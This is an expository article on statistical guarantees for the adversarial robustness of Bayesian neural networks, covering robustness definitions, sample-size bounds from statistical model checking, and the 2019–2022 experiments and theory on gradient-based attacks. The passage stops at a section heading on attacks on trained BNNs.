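# Statistical guarantees for the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks

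## Bayesian neural networks and two meanings of robustness

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, instead of a single value for each. One set of weights drawn from that distribution gives an ordinary network, so a BNN amounts to a population of networks, some easier to mislead than others. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed how to estimate the share of this population that a small hostile change to an input can mislead. They draw networks, check each one, and stop once they have a statistical guarantee that the estimate is off by more than a chosen error only with a small probability, also chosen in advance.

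A BNN normally makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of many sampled networks. This average can withstand an attack even when an adversary could fool each network individually, and it can fail even when most of the networks withstand the attack. "Robust" can therefore describe either the individual networks or the averaged prediction.

### Adversarial examples and verifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The formal definition starts from a test input $x^*$, such as a photograph of a traffic sign, and an *input region* $T$, the set of inputs the adversary may choose from. Usually $T$ contains everything within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$. In its traffic-sign experiments, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker,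 Patane and colleagues, 2023) lets each of a picture's 2,352 colour values change by at most 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale. Even if the adversary may move only in whole steps, $T$ can hold up to $5^{2352}$ pictures, too many to check one at a time.

An ordinary classifier $f$ gives each class a score and answers with the highest. It is robust on $T$ if the right class $y$ keeps the lead throughout:

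$$f_i(x) < f_y(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in T \text{ and every class } i\neq y.$$

An *attack* searches for a violation, typically by following the network's gradient towards inputs where the correct class scores lower relative to the others. A successful attack proves that a violation exists by finding one, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, since a better search might still succeed.

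A *verifier* is a program that checks the whole of $T$ at once for inputs that break the requirement. It might compute the smallest lead that the right class has anywhere in $T$ and check that it is above zero. The exact computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method completes it for every network in time polynomial in the problem's size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore divides verifiers into those that approximate the answer and those that use more computation to get a complete one. An approximate verifier can still be sound, meaning that it never passes a network that has a violation, though it may fail to confirm a network that has none.

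### Networks with random weights

Training a BNN begins with a *prior* $p(w)$, a distribution over the weight vector $w$ that one chooses before seeing any data. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ enter through the *likelihood* $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, the probability of the observed labels if the weights were $w$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over the weights once the data are taken into account:

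$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

In a classifier the likelihood comes from the softmax function, which turns the raw scores of a network into positive numbers that add up to one. For class $h$ out of $C$ classes,

$$\sigma_h(f^w(x))=\frac{e^{f^w_h(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{f^w_j(x)}}.$$

Here $f^w$ is the *sampled network*, the ordinary network with its weights fixed at $w$. To classify a new input, the BNN averages these numbers over the posterior:

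$$\bar\sigma_h(x)=\int \sigma_h(f^w(x))\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) presents it as one case of a posterior mean. In classification, the usual decision is the class with the highest average probability, which is the best choice if all mistakes are equally bad. In regression, the usual decision is the average of the numerical outputs.

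Networks drawn from the posterior tend to disagree more where the data are sparse. Researchers hoped that this disagreement would expose adversarial inputs. Cardelli and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the early attempts. An attacker may be able to build adversarial examples on which the uncertainty is small, and the uncertainty measures describe one input at a time, whereas the adversary can choose any input in $T$.

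No formula gives the posterior of a neural network, because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights, so in practice it has to be approximated. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) generates a chain of weight vectors, each from the one before, and uses equations of motion from physics to explore the possible weights faster. It assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior and becomes exact as the chain grows without limit. However, it is hard to apply to large networks, and any actual run produces only a finite collection of weight vectors.

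Variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior with a simple distribution $q(w)$, usually a Gaussian, whose parameters are adjusted to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Using a Gaussian assumes that the posterior is roughly Gaussian and, in the common version with a diagonal covariance matrix, that the weights are independent.

Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) multiplies trained weights by random variables that are either 0 or 1, so drawing a network only requires sampling these variables. The method relies on the strong assumption that networks drawn from the posterior look like one trained network with random parts missing.

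A robustness probability computed from $q(w)$ describes networks sampled from $q(w)$. If $q(w)$ approximates the exact posterior poorly, this probability may be far from the one the exact posterior would give, even if the rest of the calculation is accurate.

A verifier for ordinary networks checks only one set of weights at a time, so it cannot by itself establish that a BNN is robust. Checking one sampled network does not show what share of the posterior would pass, and a Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks. Checking the network whose weights are the posterior means is not enough either, because nonlinearity generally makes its output differ from the average of the sampled networks' outputs. Verifiers can still be used as components of BNN methods. Cardelli and colleagues apply one to each sampled network, and later methods extend the technique to whole ranges of weights.

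### The two problems of 2019

Cardelli and colleagues posed two problems, both about the probability of failure. Problem 1 concerns the size of the change in the softmax output. For a threshold $\delta\ge 0$, the task is to compute

$$p_1=P\big(\exists x\in T:\ |\sigma(f^{w}(x^*))-\sigma(f^{w}(x))|>\delta\ \big|\ \mathcal{D}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ without a subscript stands for the whole list of softmax outputs and the bars for some chosen measure of distance between two such lists. In words, $p_1$ is the probability that a sampled network has some input in $T$ at which its output moves by more than $\delta$ from its output at $x^*$. If $p_1\le\eta$, the BNN counts as robust with probability at least $1-\eta$. The region $T$ only has to be bounded. It need not contain $x^*$, and it may be a finite list of inputs that some attack has produced.

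In Problem 2 the class itself has to change:

$$p_2=P\big(\exists x\in T:\ \mathbf{m}(x^*)\neq\mathbf{m}(x)\ \big|\ \mathcal{D}\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{m}(x)$ denotes a class drawn at random, with probability $\bar\sigma_h(x)$ for class $h$, rather than the class with the highest score. This is equivalent to drawing a network and then drawing a class from its softmax output. If $\bar\sigma_h(x)$ is 0.7 for "seven" and 0.3 for "one", the input is classified as "one" 30% of the time.

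If this definition is read literally, and each of infinitely many inputs in $T$ has its own independent draw, some draw will almost certainly differ from the one at $x^*$, however stable the network. The procedure that Cardelli and colleagues describe draws a class for $x^*$ and then examines only one other input, the point of $T$ at which that class is least likely. Even there, a network under attack may return the right class by chance, with whatever probability it still assigns to that class.

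The two problems respond to different kinds of uncertainty. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it. *Data uncertainty* is noise in the thing being modelled, such as a digit written so badly that it could be a one or a seven, and it would remain even if the right weights were known. Suppose every network in the posterior gives such a digit a probability of 0.5 for each class, and does the same for every picture in $T$. The outputs don't change, so $p_1$ is 0 for any $\delta$. But two labels drawn independently from these outputs disagree half the time, so $p_2$ is already 1/2 when $T$ contains a single altered picture. Now suppose the digit is clear, and half the posterior keeps the probability of the right class at 0.99 while an adversary can push the other half down to 0.01. With $\delta=0.5$ on that probability, $p_1$ is 1/2, entirely because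 of model uncertainty.

Problem 1 thus isolates model uncertainty, while Problem 2 mixes it with data uncertainty. A high $p_2$ may mean that the input is ambiguous and the answer can change without an adversary. Cardelli and colleagues compared the problems on handwritten digits and found that Problem 2 behaves much like Problem 1 with an implicit threshold, roughly the output shift that causes a misclassification.

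### Robust networks and robust decisions

Later work mostly uses a simpler definition, in which the requirement is a fixed *safe set* $S$ of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\text{Prob}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(\forall x\in T:\ f^w(x)\in S\big).$$

*Probabilistic robustness*, $P_{\text{safe}}$, is the probability that a sampled network's output lies in the acceptable set $S$ for every input in $T$. The failure probability is $p=1-P_{\text{safe}}$. In one of their examples, the BNN learns the curve $y=x^3$ from noisy points, $T$ is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and $S$ is the interval from −5 to 5. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of sampled curves that stay between −5 and 5 throughout $T$. For a classifier, $S$ can be the set of outputs in which a given class has the highest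 score.

Problem 1 does not quite fit this form, because it compares each network with its own output at $x^*$. It therefore measures only stability, while $P_{\text{safe}}$ can measure stability and correctness together. For example, a sampled network that mistakes a seven for a one at $x^*$ and throughout $T$, always with the same confidence, satisfies the condition in Problem 1 but fails if $S$ is fixed as "seven has the highest score".

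In $P_{\text{safe}}$, only the weights are random, and the adversary can pick the worst input in $T$. Other recent work on probabilistic verification, including *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fixes the weights and draws the input at random. Its probabilities therefore describe random disturbances instead of an adversary's choice.

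*Decision robustness* concerns the answer that the BNN gives after averaging. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the final decision at $x$, which for a classifier is the class with the largest $\bar\sigma_h(x)$. The decision is robust if

$$\hat y(x)\in S\quad\text{for every } x\in T.$$

This is a yes-or-no property, whereas $P_{\text{safe}}$ is a number between 0 and 1. The definition of $P_{\text{safe}}$ also lets the adversary pick a different input for each sampled network, but overturning the decision requires a single input that shifts the average of the whole population.

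Suppose, for example, that the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, each with a different weak point in $T$. Each network gives the right class probability 0.9 everywhere except at its own weak point, where it gives 0.1. No network is correct on all of $T$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. But only one network errs at each weak point, so the averaged probability of the right class there is $(0.9+0.9+0.1)/3\approx 0.63$. Elsewhere it is 0.9, so the decision based on the average is correct on all of $T$.

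Conversely, a BNN can decide wrongly even when most of its posterior is correct. In a task with two classes, suppose 60% of the posterior gives the right class probability 0.51 at every input in $T$, while the other 40% gives it 0.01. Only the larger group is correct, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.6. The average probability is $0.6\times0.51+0.4\times0.01=0.31$, so the BNN chooses the wrong class. A higher $P_{\text{safe}}$ does not by itself prevent this. If 99% of the posterior gave the right class 0.501 and 1% gave it 0.01, the average would be about 0.496 and the decision would still be wrong.

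What rescues the connection is a margin. Wicker and colleagues proved in 2020 that $P_{\text{safe}}$ can never exceed the probability that a sampled network is safe at any one input in $T$. They also proved that if $S$ requires output $i$ to be greater than some positive number $a$, then

$$a\,P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)\;\le\;\inf_{x\in T}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[f^w_i(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the lowest average output anywhere in $T$. The inequality requires nonnegative outputs, which softmax provides. In the example with 60% and 40%, $a$ is 0.5, so the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.30 on the average. The actual average is 0.31, so the bound is nearly exact, but it is too low to guarantee the decision. If $S$ required the right class to get more than 0.9, any $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.56 would put the average above one half and make the decision safe.

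Someone who deploys a single network drawn from the posterior needs $P_{\text{safe}}$, while someone who deploys the average needs decision robustness. Wicker and colleagues also recommend decision robustness for showing that a classification is correct. They suggest $P_{\text{safe}}$ for inputs unlike anything in the training data. If it is low for every class, they argue, the sampled networks disagree and the BNN is rightly uncertain. This inference may not hold when $T$ is larger than a single point. For example, the three networks with separate weak points have a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0 for every class but agree almost everywhere.

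## Estimating robustness by sampling networks and checking each one

A sampled network either violates the requirement somewhere in $T$ or it doesn't, so drawing a network and checking it is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "fail" with unknown probability $p$. Enough tosses give a good estimate of $p$, but it is difficult to decide how many are needed.

### Statistical model checking

Cardelli and colleagues took their procedure from statistical model checking, a family of methods for estimating the probability that a random system has some property. Conventional model checking explores every state a system can reach, and large systems have too many. The statistical version simulates random runs and counts how many have the property. Researchers first used it to decide whether a probability lies above or below a threshold, and later to estimate the probability itself. For the first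 task, *Statistical Model Checking the 2018 Edition!* describes the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two candidate probabilities, one on each side of the threshold, fit the results so far.

For a BNN, a sampled network takes the place of a run, and a verifier tests it. Each test can be slow, so Cardelli and colleagues wanted to test as few networks as possible. They adapted a scheme from *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018), which addresses a similar problem. One of its examples is a small working water-treatment plant on which every run took time and money.

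### The algorithm

The user chooses an error bound $\theta$ and an error probability $\gamma$. The estimate $\hat p$ should then satisfy

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le\gamma.$$

If one repeated the whole procedure many times, at most a share $\gamma$ of the estimates would miss $p$ by more than $\theta$. The user also chooses a number $\alpha$ smaller than $\gamma$, which sets aside part of the permitted error probability for a confidence interval. Algorithm 1 of the 2019 paper then repeats these steps:

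1. Draw a weight vector $w$ from the posterior or its approximation. For Problem 2, also draw a class for the test input $x^*$.
2. Run a verifier on the network $f^w$ to find out whether any input in $T$ violates the requirement.
3. Record 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and add the result to the count $k$ of violations among the $n$ networks so far.
4. Update the estimate $\hat p=k/n$ and compute an interval $[a,b]$ that should contain $p$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
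5. Use the interval to recompute how many networks are needed.
6. Stop if $n$ has reached that number. Otherwise draw another network.

In step 2, Cardelli and colleagues used a verifier that Ruan and colleagues published in 2018. It finds the points of $T$ where the network's output is lowest and highest. One of these is the worst case, so it is enough to test the requirement there.

Because a 1 marks a violation, $\hat p$ estimates the failure probability, although the pseudocode labels it a "robustness probability estimator". The estimate of robustness is $1-\hat p$, with the same error bound.

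### How many networks are enough

The simplest answer comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which Jegourel and colleagues call the Okamoto bound. For $n$ independent draws,

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

The guarantee holds if the right-hand side is at most $\gamma$. Taking logarithms of $2e^{-2n\theta^2}\le\gamma$ gives $2n\theta^2\ge\ln(2/\gamma)$, and hence

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}.$$

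Cardelli and colleagues set both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.075 in all their experiments. With these values, the formula gives 291.9, so 292 networks suffice.

This number of draws doesn't depend on $p$, so one can compute it before sampling any networks. It therefore has to be large enough for the worst case, $p=1/2$. The variance of $\hat p$ is $p(1-p)/n$, which is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$ than at $p=1/2$. A BNN that almost always passes or almost always fails should therefore need fewer draws.

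An inequality that Pascal Massart proved in 1990 makes use of this, but it requires knowing $p$. Jegourel and colleagues replaced the unknown $p$ with the least favourable end of the confidence interval. In the notation of the 2019 paper, the required number is

$$n>\frac{2}{9\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\times\begin{cases}(3b+\theta)\,(3(1-b)-\theta)&\text{if } b<1/2,\\[2pt](3(1-a)+\theta)\,(3a+\theta)&\text{if } a>1/2,\\[2pt](3/2+\theta)^2&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

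The interval misses $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If it contains $p$, a sample large enough for the interval's least favourable value is also large enough for $p$, so the estimate is off by more than $\theta$ with probability at most $\gamma-\alpha$. Adding the two bounds gives an error probability of at most $\gamma$.

The saving is easier to see after rewriting the case $b<1/2$ as

$$n>\frac{2}{\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\,\Big(b+\frac{\theta}{3}\Big)\Big(1-b-\frac{\theta}{3}\Big).$$

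The product of the last two factors is nearly $b(1-b)$, the variance of a single toss with bias $b$. It is at most 1/4 and shrinks as $b$ approaches 0.

With $\alpha=0.05$, the value used in the experiments, the formula requires at most 171 networks when the upper end of the interval is 0.1 or less, and 181 when the lower end is 0.9 or more. The numbers differ because the second case has $3a+\theta$ where an exact mirror image of the first would have $3a-\theta$. An earlier paper, *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017), has the minus sign in a proof but the plus sign in the theorem itself. The plus sign makes the required sample slightly larger than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

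The 2018 paper's pseudocode also contains a factor of 2 that its theorem lacks. The paper's reported sample sizes are too small to have come from the pseudocode's formula, and Cardelli and colleagues follow the theorem.

Setting aside $\alpha$ increases the number of networks required, because $\ln(2/(\gamma-\alpha))$ is a third larger here than $\ln(2/\gamma)$. Near $p=1/2$ the interval brings no reduction to offset this, and an interval that contains 1/2 would require 430 networks. The algorithm therefore uses the smaller of this number and the Chernoff–Hoeffding number, so it never draws more than 292. Cardelli and colleagues found that the Chernoff–Hoeffding number is smaller when the relevant end of the interval lies between about 0.23 and 0.79. The best $\alpha$ depends on the unknown $p$, but Jegourel and colleagues advise choosing it closer to 0 than to $\gamma$. The 2019 setting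 instead gives two thirds of the permitted error probability to the interval.

Massart's inequality, as Jegourel and colleagues state it, requires $\theta$ to be smaller than both $p$ and $1-p$, but its guarantee also holds for the most robust BNNs, those with $p$ below 0.075. When $p<\theta$, the estimate can't be more than $\theta$ below $p$, since it can't be negative, and the part of the inequality that limits overestimates still holds.

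### A run without failures

Suppose that every sampled network passes. The result depends on the type of confidence interval, which the pseudocode leaves open. The Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from the exact binomial distribution, contains $p$ with at least the stated probability for every $p$ and every fixed $n$. With no failures its lower end is 0 and its upper end is

$$b=1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}.$$

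After 93 networks, $b$ is about 0.0389 and the formula requires 94. After 94 networks, $b$ is about 0.0385 and the formula requires 93, so the run stops.

The estimate is then $\hat p=0$, and the guarantee is that $p$ is at most 0.075, so at least 92.5% of the posterior is robust. Such a bound is false in at most 7.5% of runs. Some networks in the posterior may still be vulnerable. If 1% of the posterior were, 94 draws would miss it 39% of the time.

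The results support the slightly stronger conclusion, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is below 0.032. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, no run can stop before its 94th network, so the first 94 results form a sample of fixed size. If $p$ were above 0.032, the chance of 94 passes in a row would be less than 5%.

The Wald interval found in many textbooks can make the algorithm stop too early, because the interval's width depends on the observed variance. If no network has failed, that variance is 0, the interval shrinks to a single point, and the algorithm stops after only 38 draws. In simulations by Jegourel and colleagues with $\theta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $p=0.01$, the Wald version stayed within the error bound in 92.5% of 200 runs, below the required 95%.

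### The cost of precision

The sample size is proportional to $1/\theta^2$, so halving the error bound $\theta$ quadruples the number of networks needed. With $\gamma$ still at 0.075, the Chernoff–Hoeffding formula requires about 16,400 networks for $\theta=0.01$ and 1.64 million for $\theta=0.001$. Lowering the error probability $\gamma$ requires far fewer extra networks because $\gamma$ appears only inside a logarithm. With $\theta=0.075$, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.075 to 0.001 raises the number from 292 to 676.

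Very small failure probabilities call for a different kind of test. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, one can fix $n$ in advance and require that no network fails. The sample must be large enough that a BNN with $p=10^{-6}$ would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-10^{-6})^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3\text{ million}.$$

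Estimating $p$ to within one in a million by the Chernoff–Hoeffding formula, at the same confidence, would take about 1.8 trillion sampled networks. The test that needs fewer samples allows no failures, and even a BNN whose true $p$ is one in ten million would produce at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the networks are drawn independently from the distribution of interest and that each 0 or 1 is the correct answer for its network. In practice, any of these assumptions can be false.

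The verifier has to give the right answer for each network. If it is sound but incomplete, and one counts every unconfirmed network as a failure, the procedure estimates a value that is at least $p$. If an attack replaces the verifier, the procedure estimates how often the attack succeeds, which is at most $p$. The sampling error has the same guarantee in both cases, but neither estimate has to be close to $p$, however many networks one draws. Cardelli and colleagues used both a verifier and attacks, so how each of their results relates to $p$ depends on which method they used.

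When the draws come from an approximation $q(w)$, the guarantee applies to $q(w)$. If $q(w)$ and the exact posterior differ by at most $d$ in the probability they give to any set of weight vectors, the estimate could miss the exact posterior's failure probability by up to $\theta+d$. Drawing more networks allows a smaller $\theta$ but leaves $d$ unchanged, and for a neural network $d$ is normally unknown.

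VI and MCD can easily produce independent draws because each draw starts afresh, but successive states of an HMC chain are not independent. Cardelli and colleagues took only five small integration steps between states, so neighbouring states may have been very similar. If the pass-or-fail results of states $j$ steps apart had correlation $0.9^j$, for example, 292 successive states would estimate $p$ about as precisely as 16 independent draws, and would not provide the guarantee that 292 independent draws do.

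One can restore independence by storing the chain and drawing states from it at random, with replacement. The guarantee then applies to the stored collection, not to the posterior. If the collection is small enough, it is simpler to check every network in it, which also removes the sampling error.

Finally, the guarantee holds for one test input at a time. In one experiment, Cardelli and colleagues estimated robustness for 50 images. With $\gamma=0.075$ for each, as many as 3.75 of the 50 estimates could be off by more than $\theta$ on average. The probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate error probabilities (the *union bound*), so setting $\gamma=0.075/50=0.0015$ for each image puts all 50 estimates within $\theta$ with probability at least 92.5%. This raises the Chernoff–Hoeffding number from 292 networks to 640. The union bound doesn't require the errors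 to be independent, so the same 640 networks can be used for every image. The verifier still has to check each network on each image, which makes 32,000 checks.

### Does repeated checking break the guarantee?

Algorithm 1 checks the data after every draw and stops as soon as the data seem sufficient. A confidence interval that is valid for a fixed sample size may not be valid under such a rule. In 2017, Jegourel and colleagues explained how this can go wrong in a simpler scheme that stops once the interval is narrow enough. A long streak of identical results can make the interval too narrow, and the scheme may then stop before later draws correct it.

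The same objection applies in principle to their own algorithm. Their proof adds the probability that the interval misses $p$ to the probability of a large error at a given $n$. But the algorithm computes a new interval after each draw and allows each one the full $\alpha$. The proof doesn't account for the chance that the algorithm stops on an interval that misses $p$.

Later work on statistical model checking treats this problem more strictly. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method *sound* if it achieves the promised confidence for every possible $p$. They show that checking an interval's width after every sample is not sound in general. Of the ten tools in their survey that estimate a probability to a chosen precision, only two used a provably sound method by default.

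Budde and colleagues classify the method of Jegourel and colleagues as sound, but they describe it as a two-step method that uses part of the permitted error to compute a rough interval and then calculates the sample size from that interval. This is sound if the second step uses fresh draws, because the sample size is then fixed before those draws begin. The algorithms printed in 2017, 2018 and 2019 instead update the interval after every draw, so the classification doesn't establish whether they are sound.

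Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare reusing the full error allowance to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They use the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their mean, to show that someone who can sample without limit and choose when to stop is certain to eventually reach an interval that excludes the true value.

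Algorithm 1 can't miss its guarantee by much, since it stops after at most 292 draws and its inequalities are conservative. At $p=1/2$, practically every run continues to 292 draws, and the probability of an error above 0.075 is about 1%, compared with the permitted 7.5%. If $p$ is just above 0.075, the estimate can be too low by more than $\theta$ only when the first 94 networks all pass, which has a probability of about 0.0007. In simulations with Clopper–Pearson intervals, Jegourel and colleagues found the estimate within the error bound in at least 99% of 200 runs at each of seven values of $p$, where the target was 95%. They used $\theta=0.01$ and a much smaller $\alpha$ than the 2019 experiments. The algorithm therefore probably meets its guarantee at the 2019 setting, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

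Several fixes have proven guarantees. Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals that, with the promised probability, all contain the true value. Sampling can then stop at any time, but each interval has to be wider than one designed for checking the data only once. The two-step method also works, but at the 2019 setting it would need about 180 networks in total even if none failed.

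The simplest repair is to fix the sample size in advance. The Chernoff–Hoeffding sample size of 292 is sufficient, but Budde and colleagues recommend the smallest sample for which even the widest possible Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough. For $\theta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.05$, this reduces the required sample size from 18,445 to 9,701. For $\theta=\gamma=0.075$, the same calculation gives roughly 150 networks, with the midpoint of the interval as the estimate. That is about half of 292, though more than the 94 sampled in a run without failures.

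## What the experiments and attacks found

In 2019, verifiers were too slow for large networks or whole images, so Cardelli and colleagues ran a verifier in only one small experiment and used attacks in the others.

### A verifier on two digits

For the verifier experiment, the researchers trained a fully connected network with 512 hidden units to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and picked two test images at random. The verifier of Ruan and colleagues could not process all the pixels at once, so the adversary could change only one small marked feature of each image. $T$ was a box of edge length $\varepsilon$ around the original image. The researchers estimated the answer to Problem 1 for many combinations of $\varepsilon$ and the output threshold $\delta$, using posteriors from HMC, VI and MCD.

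Robustness necessarily fell as $\varepsilon$ grew or $\delta$ shrank, because a larger box gives the adversary more choices and a smaller threshold allows less change in the output. It changed smoothly with HMC and VI, and more markedly with HMC. With MCD it dropped from 1 to 0 almost at once, although the three BNNs were about equally accurate.

A jump like that means nearly all sampled networks cross the threshold at the same $\varepsilon$, so the posterior behaves almost like a single network. Cardelli and colleagues conjecture that MCD underestimates model uncertainty on adversarial inputs, as Myshkov and Julier had observed on ordinary inputs in 2016, and they tentatively attribute the gap between VI and HMC to VI's Gaussian assumption. Two images are too few to settle either point, and nobody had the exact posterior to compare with. Each estimate may also be off by 0.075, so sampling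 error alone can make two estimates differ by 0.15. That is far too little to explain a jump from 1 to 0, but it could make small differences between HMC and VI unreliable.

### Attacks in the verifier's place

The larger experiments used two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that raises the loss $L$, the training measure of error:

$$\tilde x = x^*+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^*)\big).$$

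Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to $T$ whenever a step leaves it. Cardelli and colleagues attacked each sampled network separately, using a picture altered specifically for that network.

They did this for 50 random MNIST test images, this time with all ten digits. Each image took 120 seconds on average, or about 0.4 seconds per network if each run used the full 292 networks. They also attacked a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights that distinguished between two classes of German traffic signs.

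When an attack replaces the verifier, the statistical guarantee covers only the attack's success rate, so the reported robustness is optimistic. If an attack fools 20% of the posterior where a perfect search would fool 60%, the procedure reports a robustness near 0.8 when the true value is 0.4. The 2019 results show this effect mildly. FGSM and PGD gave somewhat different figures, which Cardelli and colleagues attributed to FGSM being weaker, but the comparison between inference methods was the same with both attacks.

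On MNIST, the robustness of individual images tended towards 0 or 1 under variational inference (VI) and especially Monte Carlo dropout (MCD), while under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) it clustered around the mean. Weak attacks consistently failed against MCD. HMC remained more robust under strong attacks, but its digit network was only about 87% accurate. On traffic signs, HMC was the most robust method in every test but was sometimes less accurate than the other two. The sign networks were much easier to fool than the digit networks.

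These experiments used Problem 2, in which the BNN draws its label at random, so estimated robustness approaches zero only if an attack leaves the original label with almost no probability. Suppose an attack on a two-class BNN lowers that probability to 0.2 in every sampled network. Every network now gives the wrong class the higher probability, but a random draw still returns the original label 20% of the time, so the estimate settles near 0.2. If the attack lowers the probability only to 0.5, the estimate stays near 0.5. Some of HMC's advantage under strong attacks may therefore come from uncertain outputs and not from networks that withstood the attack.

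### Simulated driving

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) applies the same statistics to a BNN that steers a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using images from one front camera. The paper uses the Chernoff formula to estimate both the probability that a whole simulated run stays safe and, for each camera image, the probability that a sampled network's steering angle lies close to the angle the BNN has chosen. Neither estimate involves searching $T$ for the worst input. The results describe the weather and scenery that the simulator produced, without an adversary.

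In one scenario the car starts 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the VI controller had an estimated safety of 0.00, meaning practically every run ended in a collision. The team then added warnings. The car slowed down when fewer than 70% of sampled networks agreed with the chosen angle or when another measure of model uncertainty was high. Below 60% agreement, it braked and signalled for a human to take over. These warnings raised safety to 0.90. In the conditions the car had trained in, safety was 1.00 and it never signalled for a human.

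In the other scenario, the car enters a roundabout and must take the first exit without leaving its marked boundaries. All three controllers had trained only in clear noon weather. Across the tested weather conditions, VI scored 0.91 and HMC 0.766. MCD had a perfect score in the training weather, but its overall score was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. Michelmore and colleagues attribute HMC's result to its wide variance, which made the car cross the boundary more often. They give an error margin of 0.05 but not the number of runs. For that margin and an error probability of 0.05, the Chernoff formula would require 738 runs.

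### The argument that gradients cancel

HMC's good showing in 2019 fitted a wider hope that BNNs resist attack by their nature. In 2020 several of the same researchers offered a theoretical reason. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, considered an idealised limit with infinitely wide networks and unlimited data. Their argument has four steps:

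1. In the limit, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly. Its loss is zero on the whole *data manifold*, the set of inputs that the data source can produce.
2. The loss therefore doesn't change along the manifold. If an attack finds a gradient to follow, that gradient must point away from the manifold, towards pictures that never occur as data.
3. For every network with such a gradient $v$, there is another that agrees with it on the manifold and has the gradient $-v$. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and slopes the opposite way beside it.
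4. The data cannot distinguish the two networks. Under a flat prior they get equal posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

The conclusion is that the average gradient vanishes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0,$$

and an attack on the averaged BNN has no direction to follow.

The weak step is the last one. The existence of an opposite for each network doesn't ensure that the posterior weights balance overall. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the 2020 cancellation as a conjecture and prove it for a special case, in which the data manifold is a linear subspace. An infinitely wide BNN is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average has the form $\sum_i c_i K(x,x_i)$, where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and $K$ measures similarity.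 Suppose $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$ for a smooth function $g$. The slope of the average in a direction $v$ is then

$$\sum_i c_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i).$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace, every $v\cdot x_i$ is zero and so is the slope.

Handwritten digits don't form a linear subspace, since the sum of a one and a seven is usually not a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when the manifold is close to flat around each point. They also stress that it applies only to the average gradient. Each sampled network can still have a large gradient, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ may be low even where the theorem applies. A zero gradient at $x^*$ gives a gradient-based attack no initial direction, but there may still be an adversarial example elsewhere in $T$.

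Carbone and colleagues also tested finite networks. They attacked 500 images with $\varepsilon=0.1$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and averaged gradients over 250 posterior samples. On MNIST, the HMC network still classified 96% of images correctly under FGSM and 97% under PGD. Randomly changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ up or down reduced accuracy more, to 85%. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, but a faulty attack would produce the same pattern.

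### Attacks on trained BNNs

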